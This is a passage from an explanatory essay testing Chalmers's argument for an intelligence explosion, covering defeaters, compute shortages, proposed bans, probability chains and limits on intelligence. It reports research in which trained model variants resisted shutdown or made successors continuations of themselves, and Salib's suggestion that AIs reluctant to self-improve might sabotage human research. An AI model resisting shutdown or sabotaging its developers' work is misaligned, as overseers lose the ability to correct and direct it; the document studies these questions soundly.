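The economist Robin Hanson called the conclusion too weak for a different reason. He argued that human intelligence is rising anyway and would reach any level if people waited long enough. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the deadline. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, which would add 90 points in 300 years, far less than the difference between a mouse and a person.

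The conclusion is still much weaker than a forecast. When the philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might wipe out humanity before superintelligence arrives, Chalmers agreed that this was possible, but said he was happy enough with the limited conclusion. Somebody could therefore accept his whole argument and still expect no superintelligence, because they feel certain that humanity will destroy itself first.

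### A shortage of computing power

Suppose AI₁ has a design for a better system, AI₂, but training AI₂ would take ten times as many chips as AI₁ can get. The same facts can be described in two ways. We can say that AI₁ has the ability to build AI₂ but a shortage of chips stops it from using that ability. The shortage is then a defeater, and it does not refute the premise that each system can build a better one. Or we can say that AI₁ cannot build AI₂ because it doesn't have enough chips, in which case the premise is false.

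Chalmers notes that resource limits could count either as defeaters or as limits on what the systems can do, and says that the choice will not matter much for his purposes. The choice doesn't affect whether AI₂ appears, but it does affect what the argument proves. If every shortage counts as a defeater, no shortage can make the premise false, but the conclusion then describes only a world with plentiful supplies. The premise would be clearer if it specified the resources, as in "with the chips it can obtain within ten years, each system can build a better one". If AI₂ needs more chips than that, the premise is false. If that many would be enough but a blockade cuts off the supply, the blockade is a defeater.

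Researchers disagree about how much computing power AI research needs. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), sceptics hold that new ideas must eventually be tested in experiments that use a lot of computing power, so more thinking would help little without more of it. If they are right, the shortage is a permanent feature of AI research, and it seems more natural to call it a lack of ability than bad luck. Chalmers observes that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, such as energy. But he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of above-human AI, which would probably also find new ways to exploit them.

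### "Unless intelligence has a limit"

Some versions of the argument mention limits openly. *The Singularity - Overview and Framework* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, defines an intelligence explosion as a process in which each AI system creates a more intelligent one "up to some limit of intelligence or resources". This can suggest that people or machines will keep building more capable AI unless intelligence has a limit. To test that claim, take any level of capability and any date. There are four possible outcomes:

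- The level is beyond the limit of intelligence, wherever that lies.
- The level is possible, but the builders stop before reaching it.
- The level is possible and the builders keep trying, but they fail to reach it by the date.
- The builders reach it.

The claim leaves out the two middle outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the four outcomes have probabilities of 20%, 15%, 25% and 40%. A proof that there is no limit would eliminate the first, but it would raise the chance of success only from 40% to 50% (0.4/0.8 = 0.5).

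Builders might fail to find better designs because those designs are too unlike existing ones. They might also slow down or stop because they cannot control what they have built. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that researchers cannot make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems to automate research, so the difficulty of making AI safe may hold back its capabilities.

*The Singularity - Overview and Framework* gives a more cautious version of Vinge's reason to doubt that builders will stop. It argues that somebody will probably create a technology if it is feasible, might bring a strategic advantage and people have an incentive to create it. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but calling a technology feasible already assumes that its builders would succeed, and "probably" allows for exceptions.

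### Bans

Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind. He once discussed bans with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. The consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

Bills in both the United States and the United Kingdom sought to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). On 23 September, American lawmakers unveiled a bill that would make the ban permanent and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Representative Ro Khanna planned a narrower measure against self-improving AI (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Campaigners have also asked for limits on recursive self-improvement, including Brakel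 (2026) in *We must pressure AI companies*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute.

Whether such a law would be a defeater depends on how long it lasted and what it covered. Chalmers's conclusion allows centuries, so a twenty-year ban would only delay the result. Khanna's ban would end once federal safeguards existed. The permanent ban in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is a more serious obstacle. The bill defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is roughly human-level AI in Chalmers's terms, so it would block the series before it began. It provides for up to 20 years in prison. Because an American law cannot bind builders everywhere, the bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls.

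### AI that declines to build its successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. Many researchers worry that a more capable AI with different goals would threaten people, and Salib points out that it would threaten a less capable AI for the same reasons. Words such as "want" and "fear" are shorthand here for how a goal-directed system would act.

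Suppose an AI system whose goal is to make paper clips builds a more capable system to collect steel. The new system may dismantle its creator's hardware for the metal. Even if the creator copies its own objective into the new system, it will have built a stronger competitor if that objective rewards each system only for its own paper clips. Training can also produce goals that only resemble the objective. A system rewarded for making paper clips might end up with the goal of bending metal, and its successor with the goal of casting it.

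According to Salib, what an AI system does depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor, or making it share the system's goals. In three of the six possible orders, the system recognises the risk before it can align a successor, so it pauses until it has solved alignment. In the other three, it improves itself without pausing. Salib expects recognition to come first, then self-improvement, then alignment, because most people can understand the risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. AI would then plateau at about the human level, at least if the choice were left to the AI systems.

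*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view, that AI systems will probably improve themselves if they can, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Salib accepts that greater intelligence is useful in this way, so the disagreement is about whether a system's goal would survive the improvement. The goal might well survive a change that only made the system faster. Salib grants that better hardware is a relatively low-risk improvement, but argues that getting it might require building a chip factory, which people could notice, and that a large increase in speed might itself give the system new goals.

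Even if Salib is right about such systems, the argument has a narrow scope. Salib sets aside AI that has no model of its own goals and that people use as a tool for improving AI. Recursive self-improvement in the broad sense includes this use, which is much like how companies work today. Their models do much of the labour, but people decide whether to build the next one. A model's reluctance becomes a defeater only when the model can stop the work by refusing. GPT-4 could already explain the risk argument in 2024, including the version about AI threatening AI, and later models have still helped to build their successors.

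Some evidence about how models treat a successor comes from *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, in which Hao and Ho (2026) asked five models to imagine that they had developed a more capable successor and would retire once it was in use. The models chose to have the successor follow the human operator in 96% of responses. Hao and Ho also trained versions of each model on short dialogues about what "I" refers to. Versions that identified with their model family, their goal or their preferences chose the operator 41–46% of the time, and about as often made the successor a continuation of themselves.

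In another scenario, a maintainer proposed to shut the model down and give its work to an identical copy. Hao and Ho found that the original models approved in 47% of responses, versions that identified with their preferences in 84%, and versions that identified with the running process in 11%. These are answers to hypothetical multiple-choice questions, and in the successor scenario the successor already exists, so it does not test whether a model would agree to build one. But the results suggest that reluctance depends on training and is not an automatic result of intelligence, so developers may be able to train willing systems.

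### Is one willing builder enough?

A defender can reply that not everybody has to be willing. If 20 laboratories decide independently and each has a 10% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Chalmers likewise considers whether a single above-human AI that greatly values creating its successors might make an intelligence explosion inevitable.

He answers that this may be right if the willing system comes first. If it comes later, other above-human systems may be able to control it. The calculation about laboratories has a similar weakness, because the builders who are willing may not be the ones who are able. The willing laboratory might be a small one with few chips, or other laboratories might persuade a government to close it. A whole series also requires the willing builder's successors to be willing.

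However, control by others may be hard to arrange. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", an above-human AI that would prevent anyone from building more such systems until people understood the risks better. Chalmers objected that a Nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary system of equal intelligence, so a more intelligent ordinary system would probably exist by the time the Nanny was ready. Salib is more hopeful about AI systems that want to hold back, because there might be only a few of them, they might be able to inspect each other's code, and they might even sabotage human research.

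Builders also influence each other, so treating their decisions as independent can mislead. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* models the decision as a game between two players. Starting recursive self-improvement brings a player a benefit of 1 and does expected damage of r to both players. If both start and the damage adds up, each ends with 1 − 2r. These payoffs have the following consequences:

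- If r is below 1/2, both players gain when both start.
- If r is between 1/2 and 1, each does better by starting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- If r is above 1, neither has a reason to start.

The result changes if two processes are no more dangerous than one, perhaps because either all such processes end in disaster or none do. With r above 1, each player then prefers to hold back if the other holds back, and to start if the other starts. The paper compares them to neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other might as well enjoy some too. In this game, "somebody else will do it anyway" is a reason to start only for a player who expects the other to start. Agreement could keep both from starting if both believe the danger is that great. A player who thinks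 r is small would start whatever the other did.

### Conditionals and chained probabilities

"If" also causes problems when people attach probabilities to the premises. Logicians often read "if A, then C" as a material conditional, which is false only when A is true and C is false. Consider a sceptic who gives above-human AI a 10% chance of arriving, and superintelligence a 20% chance of following if it does. The chance that above-human AI arrives and superintelligence does not follow is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%, so the sceptic must call the amplification premise 92% likely if it is read as a material conditional. Most of that 92% comes from cases in which above-human AI never arrives.

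The conditional probability, the chance of superintelligence given above-human AI, is more useful. For this sceptic it is 20%. Two people can agree that the material conditional is very likely true and still disagree completely about what above-human AI would lead to.

Conditional probabilities can be multiplied along a chain. Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI has a 90% chance of arriving, that above-human AI has an 80% chance of following it, and that superintelligence has a 60% chance of following that. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 43%. The conclusion can therefore be less likely than not even when every premise is more likely than not.

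It is easy to multiply the wrong probabilities. In this example, the overall chance of above-human AI is 72% and that of superintelligence is 43%. Multiplying 0.9 by both gives 0.28, which is too low because it counts the earlier risks more than once. The extension premise fails in 180 of the 1,000 futures and the amplification premise in 288, so as material conditionals they are 82% and 71% likely. Multiplying 0.9 by both gives 0.53, which is too high. The correct method here is to add up the failures, 100 + 180 + 288 = 568, which again leaves 432 futures with superintelligence.

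If the three figures assume that no defeater intervenes, the forecast must be lower. With a 70% chance of avoiding defeaters throughout, it falls from 43% to 30%. Other routes to superintelligence raise the forecast. Suppose the 60% covers only AI improving AI, and that people reach superintelligence some other way in a quarter of the 288 futures where AI improving AI does not lead there. That adds 72 futures and brings the total, before allowing for defeaters, to 504, or about 50%.

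A single link in an argument can also contain alternatives. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, describes a rapid AI catastrophe as depending on a chain of conditions. One link requires a superintelligent system either to have the knowledge it needs already or to acquire it quickly. If it has a 50% chance of having the knowledge, and otherwise a 40% chance of acquiring it quickly, the link holds with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70%. Alternatives like this tend to raise the probability of the whole chain, while additional requirements tend to lower it. Luuk concludes that people who disagree about a fast takeoff are disagreeing about which link is implausible.

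The amplification premise is a long chain, with 49 generations in the earlier example of 10% gains. For a 60% chance that all 49 succeed, each must have about a 99% chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded. At 95% each, the chance that all succeed is only 8%. A 99% chance is more plausible if success in one generation is good evidence of success in the next, but a method that has worked 20 times may still fail on the 21st.

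## Can people build AI more capable than any human?

A series of ever better AI systems needs a first member. Under Chalmers's equivalence and extension premises, people will build this first system by reaching the human level and then going beyond it. His arguments for the two premises rely on different ways of making AI.

### Copying the brain or repeating evolution

The main argument for the equivalence premise concerns brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce the general patterns of its behaviour. Chalmers sets it out like this:

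1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate it.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

A machine here is any system of parts that interact according to laws, as the parts of a heart do. For line 2, Chalmers gives a rough timetable in his reply to critics. He expects researchers to be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections by 2100, and allows another century for the rest of the brain's structure and one more for the body and its surroundings. He admits these figures are guesses.

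Some well-known objections to AI do not affect this argument. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Even if he is right, engineers might build a device that uses the same processes, and the premise does not require AI to run on an ordinary computer. The philosopher John Searle holds that an emulated brain might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them. A more serious objection is that something non-physical, which engineers cannot reproduce, influences what the brain does. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not regard the matter as settled.

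The evolutionary argument says that because evolution produced intelligence without foresight, people should be able to produce it with foresight. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a problem with this argument. Intelligent beings will find that evolution produced them whether intelligence evolves on almost every planet or on only one in a trillion, so our own existence is poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. Octopuses are better evidence, because their intelligence evolved separately from ours and we would exist to notice if it hadn't. Chalmers still takes the evolutionary argument seriously, but after reading Shulman and Bostrom he gave it a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation.

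### Methods that people can improve

Chalmers's argument for the extension premise relies on extendible methods, those that people can easily improve:

1. If people build human-level AI, they will do so by an extendible method.
2. If they use an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend it.
3. Extending it will produce above-human AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, above-human AI will soon follow human-level AI.

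The usual method of producing human-level intelligence is to have children, and it is not obviously extendible. Parents cannot have cleverer children by becoming better at conceiving them, although genetic engineering might one day change that. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because making an already accurate copy of a brain more accurate does not produce a better mind.

Machine learning seems different. A developer who has trained a human-level system can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer, and there is no obvious reason why both methods should stop working at the human level. Chalmers makes a similar point about artificial evolution, in which a program varies and selects AI systems over many generations, and about programs written by hand.

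The possibility of brain emulation is the best reason to think that human-level AI is possible, but emulation is hard to extend, and its possibility doesn't show that machine learning, which is easier to extend, can reach the human level. Chalmers has two replies to this problem. He thinks that if human-level AI is possible at all, some learning or evolutionary process should be able to produce it. He also thinks that emulated brains would help people find an extendible method, because researchers could run them on fast hardware, modify them, or study them to learn how thinking works. The second reply is more secure, because a laboratory that could emulate a good scientist could run a thousand copies to work on the problem.

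### How far must a method extend?

McDermott (2012), in *Response to The Singularity by David Chalmers*, objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that the extension premise requires only a small, finite extension, enough to get from human-level to above-human AI. He expects more intelligent systems to find new methods for the later steps.

The reply is right about unlimited extension, but the extension may not be so small. By Chalmers's definitions, the method must cover the whole range from an average person to someone like Alan Turing. Chalmers himself says that someone like Turing can design a computer, while an average person can design nothing of importance. An extendible method guarantees some improvement, but not necessarily that much, so line 3 of the argument needs support beyond the definition of "extendible". The best support is that the range of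 human ability is probably narrow compared with the range of possible minds.

McDermott also gave a mathematical form of the objection, based on the conjecture that P ≠ NP. If the conjecture is true, no program can efficiently solve every case of certain hard problems, such as finding the best possible timetable. McDermott's definition of an extendible method requires the improved programs to solve ever larger problems of this kind efficiently, which no method could do if P ≠ NP. But people can't do it either, and a program can be far better than any person at making timetables without always finding the best one.

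A different objection is that people are at a local maximum of intelligence. Imagine every possible mind as a point in a landscape, with more intelligent minds on higher ground. A walker on top of a small hill can see a mountain in the distance, but every step from the hilltop leads down. If human minds are on such a hilltop, small changes to a human-like design would only make it worse, even if far more intelligent minds are possible. (The stronger claim that no mind could be much more intelligent than ours is a claim about absolute limits.)

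Chalmers answers that the landscape has an enormous number of dimensions, so at least one direction probably leads up. If a design has 20 independent features and each has an even chance of allowing an improvement, the chance that none does is about one in a million. But this calculation treats the human design as a random point, and evolution tends to stop at peaks. A better reply is that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not intelligence, so there is no particular reason to expect that it stopped at a peak of intelligence. Engineers can also start from a quite different design, which Chalmers calls "hill-leaping", as they did when they trained neural networks on text instead of copying a brain.

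### Landgrebe and Smith's case that human-level AI is impossible

The objections so far allow that people might match human intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, deny it, and say that engineers will never match even a crow. Their argument, slightly condensed, is:

1. The only way to build human-level AI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
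2. To emulate a system, people need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. It is impossible to build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. So human-level AI is impossible.

A complex system in this sense, such as a turbulent fluid, depends on its history and surroundings in ways that make its behaviour unpredictable. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so they are not appealing to a soul. They use "impossible" to mean mathematically impossible, not beyond present technology, and they compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine. If they are right, the equivalence premise is false and the series never begins.

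The argument is valid, but Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, disputes the first three lines. Line 3 needs a proof that no mathematical method could work, like Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will halt. Rapaport says that Landgrebe and Smith show only that known methods fail. He adds that they rely on a complex-systems textbook that describes such systems as algorithmic.

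Line 2 requires more accuracy than AI needs. A weather model can't predict whether it will rain on a given day next year, but it can simulate realistic weather. Similarly, an emulated brain would not have to do exactly what a particular person would have done. Rapaport points out that human intelligence covers a range, and AI only has to fall within it.

Line 1 is the least plausible, because two systems can do the same job in different ways, as two programs can sort the same list by different procedures. Developers of language models do not start from a model of the brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that human conversation varies too much for anyone to collect a representative sample to train on. But this is a prediction about how trained systems will handle new situations, not a theorem, and later evidence counts against it. The first edition came out in the same week as ChatGPT, and models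 trained on unrepresentative text now converse about almost anything. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) still keep the core argument in the second edition and apply it to large language models as well.

### What the AI of late 2026 shows

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct after several independent checking programs accepted it.

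Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had released hundreds of results from an internal model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 major open problems to the model and published results on 372 of them. About 234 of those results (63%) were full solutions, and another 27% settled special cases. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

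These results are evidence for the extension premise. They show that machine learning does not stall at the human level in mathematics, a field many people regard as one of the hardest tests of human thought. They also suggest that the method is still producing gains. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had found a related new result. However, some of the difference between August and November may be due to Alpöge's guidance rather than a better model.

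The results do not show that above-human AI exists, because such an AI must be more intelligent overall than the most intelligent person. A pocket calculator surpasses everyone at arithmetic, but nobody calls it more intelligent than people. Today's models surpass people across a far wider range of tasks, but their performance is uneven even within mathematics. The model that solved some 234 open problems failed to fully solve about 94% of those it was given. The Riemann proof is nearly unreadable. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it would fill about 60,000 pages if written out, and that Alpöge published no explanation of it. So far, AI has advanced much further at finding proofs than at explaining them.

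Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that AI could not have found the proof alone, because an exceptional mathematician guided it for months. Marcus thinks an AI with general human-level intelligence would not have needed that guidance. This is a fair point about the Riemann proof, but it does not apply to most of OpenAI's results, for which the AI needed little more than a statement of the problem.

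Mathematics may also be unusually favourable to AI because a computer can check a proof. A model can make millions of attempts and learn which ones work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that the same methods should work for anything people can definitely test. If so, the extension premise is well supported for programming and much less so for diplomacy, where a good decision can turn out badly and nobody can replay the negotiations to find out why.

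### AI that surpasses people at AI research

Yudkowsky's list of things people can test includes making AI better at making AI, which matters more to the recursive argument than diplomacy does. That argument relies only on the ability to build AI, so the extension premise can be replaced with a narrower claim, that people will build AI that is better at AI research than the best human researchers.

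Landgrebe and Smith would reject the narrower claim too. They argue that an AI system starting an intelligence explosion would have to persuade people to help it with very complex goals, and that only an AI with general human-level intelligence could persuade them. But AI companies already want better AI, so they supply the chips, data and staff without any persuasion from their models.

How far mathematical ability carries over to AI research is less clear. Some of the work is easy to test, such as making a program run faster. Choosing which experiments to run is harder to test, because researchers don't see the results of the ones they rejected. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge made choices of this kind when he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude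 made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

A team of people and AI could also start the series, since recursive self-improvement in the broad sense includes their joint work. The human work would limit the pace, as slow experiments would, unless AI took over some of the decisions or helped people decide faster.

An AI system that surpassed people only at AI research could still make the original extension premise true indirectly. It would not itself be more intelligent than every person, but it could help to design a system that was.

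## How does the conclusion depend on an upper limit to intelligence?

A series of ever better AI systems may start well and then run into a ceiling, a level of intelligence that no system can exceed, either at all or with given resources and methods. It is easy to run together three claims about ceilings:

- A ceiling exists.
- Any ceiling lies far above the human level.
- Builders can get far above the human level from where they are now, with resources they can obtain.

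The argument for superintelligence can hold even if intelligence has an upper limit, as long as the limit is above the threshold for superintelligence and systems can improve enough to reach that threshold. Suppose, as before, that people score 100 and superintelligence begins at 10,000. A limit of 5,000 would rule superintelligence out, but a limit of 100,000 would stop the series only after superintelligence had arrived. Even with the higher limit, the argument would fail if every system that people know how to build stopped improving at 300.

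Good's claim fits this reading. Loosemore and Goertzel remark that his idea was more about how the explosion begins than how far it goes.

A ceiling is a bigger problem for Chalmers's formal version, because any ceiling makes strict tracking false. If nothing can exceed 100,000, a system at 99,000 cannot build one 10% better than itself, even though people could build one 10% better than themselves. The version that stops after 49 generations of 10% gains avoids this problem unless the ceiling comes earlier. A ceiling at twice the human level would end such a series after 7 generations, and one at ten times the human level would end it after 24.

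Steady progress is weak evidence of how far away a ceiling is. In the simplest model of growth towards a ceiling, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. A system at 1% of its ceiling grows at 99% of the original rate, and a system at 0.1% grows at 99.9%. This difference is too small to measure in AI progress, even though the second system's ceiling is ten times as high relative to its current level.

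### Is human intelligence close to the maximum?

Chalmers sees little reason to think that people are near any limit on intelligence set by physics or the principles of computation. He says it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to one. The thought is that human intelligence depends on evolutionary history, while the limit depends on physics and mathematics, so it would be a coincidence if the two were close.

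If human intelligence is at the upper limit, that need not be a coincidence, because evolution could have raised it until it could go no higher. But evolution may have stopped earlier because of biological constraints. The brain uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of the energy of a resting body, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Engineers do not face these constraints. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains.

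Bostrom gives a more positive reason in *Superintelligence* to doubt that the limit is close to human intelligence. Because people built a technological civilisation soon, by evolutionary standards, after their ancestors became clever enough, they are probably near the minimum intelligence required. The differences between people also suggest that there is no ceiling just above ordinary human ability. If there were, the ablest people would bunch together beneath it, as marks do at the top of an exam that is too easy.

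An upper limit at the human level is even harder to defend now that OpenAI's model has solved hundreds of problems that mathematicians had not solved.

The argument needs a ceiling *far* above the human level, and none of this shows that there is one. The evidence counts strongly against a ceiling at the human level, but much less strongly against one at three or ten times that level. Suppose someone is sure that the ceiling lies between 1 and 1,000,000 times the human level, and thinks it equally likely to fall in each of the six factors of ten in that range. They should give a one-in-three chance to a ceiling below 100 times the human level, where superintelligence begins in the example. Different starting probabilities would give a different answer, and Chalmers's point about evolution does little to settle which ones are right.

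### Six places where progress could stop

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling, which differ in what it would take to raise them:

| What sets the ceiling | Why progress might stop there | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even an ideal reasoner must do experiments, can lose an unbalanced game and cannot predict everything | Nothing |
| Resources | The solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars | More matter and energy, which would take a very long time to reach |
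| Hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows | Another kind of computer |
| Algorithms | The best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power | Another kind of algorithm |
| Training data | Existing data contain little about some skills, especially those that people cannot put into words | New experience and experiments |
| The starting system | The first AI in the series may have limitations that stall its successors | A different first system |

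The series stops at the lowest limit that its builders cannot raise. A high physical limit would therefore not help a defender of the argument if neural networks stall at twice the human level and nobody finds an alternative.

A low limit on intelligence is harder to escape than a high one. If silicon chips limit AI to 20 times the human level, systems at that level may well invent a better kind of computer. If the limit is 1.1 times the human level, systems at that level are hardly better at inventing computers than people, who have been looking for alternatives to silicon for decades.

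Ord points out that performance may level off on tasks where a computer cannot score the answers, even with unlimited computing power.

Ord also criticises discussions that assume an explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence and then treat the resulting system as omniscient or perfectly rational. If an explosion can stall earlier, two explosions may end at different levels, and a superintelligence may still make mistakes.

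### What physics allows

The best-known physical limit on computing is Landauer's bound, the minimum heat a computer must release when it erases a bit. An erased bit ends up as 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so the computer loses the record of which it was. By the laws of thermodynamics, this loss must release at least kT ln 2 joules of heat per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins.

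At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, erasing one bit takes at least 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A device that runs on 20 watts, like the brain, could therefore erase at most about 6.7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

To compare this with the brain, we need to know how many erasures a useful operation takes. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation, assumes about ten for each arithmetic operation, which would allow 6.7 × 10²⁰ operations a second on 20 watts. Forethought also estimates that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, or about 10¹⁵ a second over 30 years. The bound is some 670,000 times higher than that on the same power. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely, but even if this one is a thousand times too low, the bound is still hundreds of times higher.

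Landauer's bound applies only to operations that destroy information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run its steps backwards, could in principle operate below it.

A bound on computation doesn't by itself limit intelligence, for two reasons. It limits the number of operations, but a better algorithm can achieve more with the same number. And the limit is on operations *per joule*, so a machine can perform more of them by using more power than the brain's 20 watts. The bound also helps a defender of the argument less than the figure of 670,000 suggests, because having more operations available doesn't guarantee that anybody knows how to turn them into more intelligence.

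Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, tried to estimate how much room is left. They measure it in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. If new software gets the same result from half as many operations, effective compute has doubled. The estimates, with Forethought's workings, are:

| Source of improvement | Possible increase in effective compute | Basis |
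|---|---|---|
| Software | 10¹² | Training a human-level AI takes 10⁵ times as many operations as a person's learning, and software could improve on human learning by a further 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ |
| Chip technology | 10⁶ | Chips do about 10¹³ operations per joule, against a Landauer limit of about 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Number of chips, using energy captured on Earth | 10⁵ | AI's share of electricity could rise 100-fold and solar power could raise the supply 3,000-fold |
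| Number of chips, using all the sun's energy | A further 10⁹ | Solar collectors in space could capture everything the sun emits |

Software alone could therefore raise effective compute by a factor of 10¹². Better chips would bring the total to 10¹⁸, making more chips on Earth to 10²³, and using all the sun's energy to 10³².

The software figure is the least certain of these and the most important, because software can improve without new factories. It depends on the assumption that a human-level AI takes 10²⁹ operations to train. If 10²⁷ were enough, AI would already be closer to human efficiency, and the room for improvement would shrink from 10¹² to 10¹⁰. Even Forethought's own assumptions give a range from 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, a factor of a million.

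It is also unclear how much the remaining software improvements would increase intelligence. Davidson and colleagues count a thousandfold rise in effective compute as one jump the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If that relationship holds, those improvements would amount to about four more such jumps. That would be a great deal of progress, but nobody knows whether it would be enough for superintelligence.

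Davidson and colleagues add that progress may slow long before it reaches any physical limit. In one of their scenarios, software quickly improves by a factor of only about 1,000, after which further progress has to wait for better chips and more factories. Superintelligence would then be physically possible, but software improvements alone would not be enough to reach it.

### The best possible reasoner

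Intelligence might also have a maximum that has nothing to do with energy. Hutter considers this possibility in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, and a measure that he and the AI researcher Shane Legg devised shows what such a maximum could look like. It scores an agent by how well it would do, on average, in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. The sum is over all the environments.

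The measure has a finite maximum because the weights add up to no more than 1 and no reward exceeds 1. For example, if three environments have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, an agent that scores 0.8, 0.4 and 0 in them gets 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.5 overall, and no agent could get more than 0.875. Even the best possible agent usually gets less than the full reward, because it starts without knowing which environment it is in and loses reward while finding out. Hutter calls the theoretical agent with the highest score AIXI. It would need infinite computing power, so nobody can build it.

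The existence of this maximum does not imply that people are close to it. An agent that scores 99% makes ten times as many mistakes as one that scores 99.9%, though the scores look similar. If we instead scored agents by 1 divided by their distance from the maximum, the scale would have no upper limit. Ord gives a similar example from engineering, where the average time between failures goes to infinity as reliability approaches 100%. The choice of programming language also affects K, and can greatly change an agent's score. The measure therefore shows that the idea of a best possible agent is coherent, but not how much better than us that agent would be.

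Hutter argues that if intelligence has a maximum, agents that reached it could differ only in speed and in the information they had, like players who had mastered perfect chess. If people were not far below the maximum, outsiders could record a society of very fast machines, replay the recording in slow motion and understand what was happening. He thinks it unlikely that people are that close.

One argument is that people are close to the upper limit in one sense, because a person with enough time, pencils and paper can carry out any computation that a machine can, so perhaps machines can only be faster. But a person doing one operation a second would need about 30 million years to match one second of work by a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and might understand nothing of the result. By this standard, a child who can patiently follow the steps is as intelligent as Turing, so the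 standard isn't useful for designing AI.

### Chaos, missing data and solved games

Some tasks have limits on performance that no amount of intelligence can overcome. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubled every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add only about 20 more.

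Missing data are another limit. If two diseases are equally common and cause exactly the same symptoms, even the best possible doctor who sees only the symptoms will be right only half the time. Doing better would take more data, such as a blood test, rather than more thinking.

In games, the limit is perfect play. Noughts and crosses always ends in a draw between perfect players, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a ten-year-old who made no mistakes. In Connect Four, the player who moves first can always win, so a superintelligence that moved second would lose to anyone who had memorised the winning strategy.

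These are real limits, but only on particular tasks. A system that can't predict the weather three months ahead can still design a house that withstands any likely storm, and one that lacks data can often choose an experiment that supplies them. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala weighs the limits of prediction against research on human expertise. He concludes that the limits are real but that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence, perhaps even mastering fields that are too hard for people.

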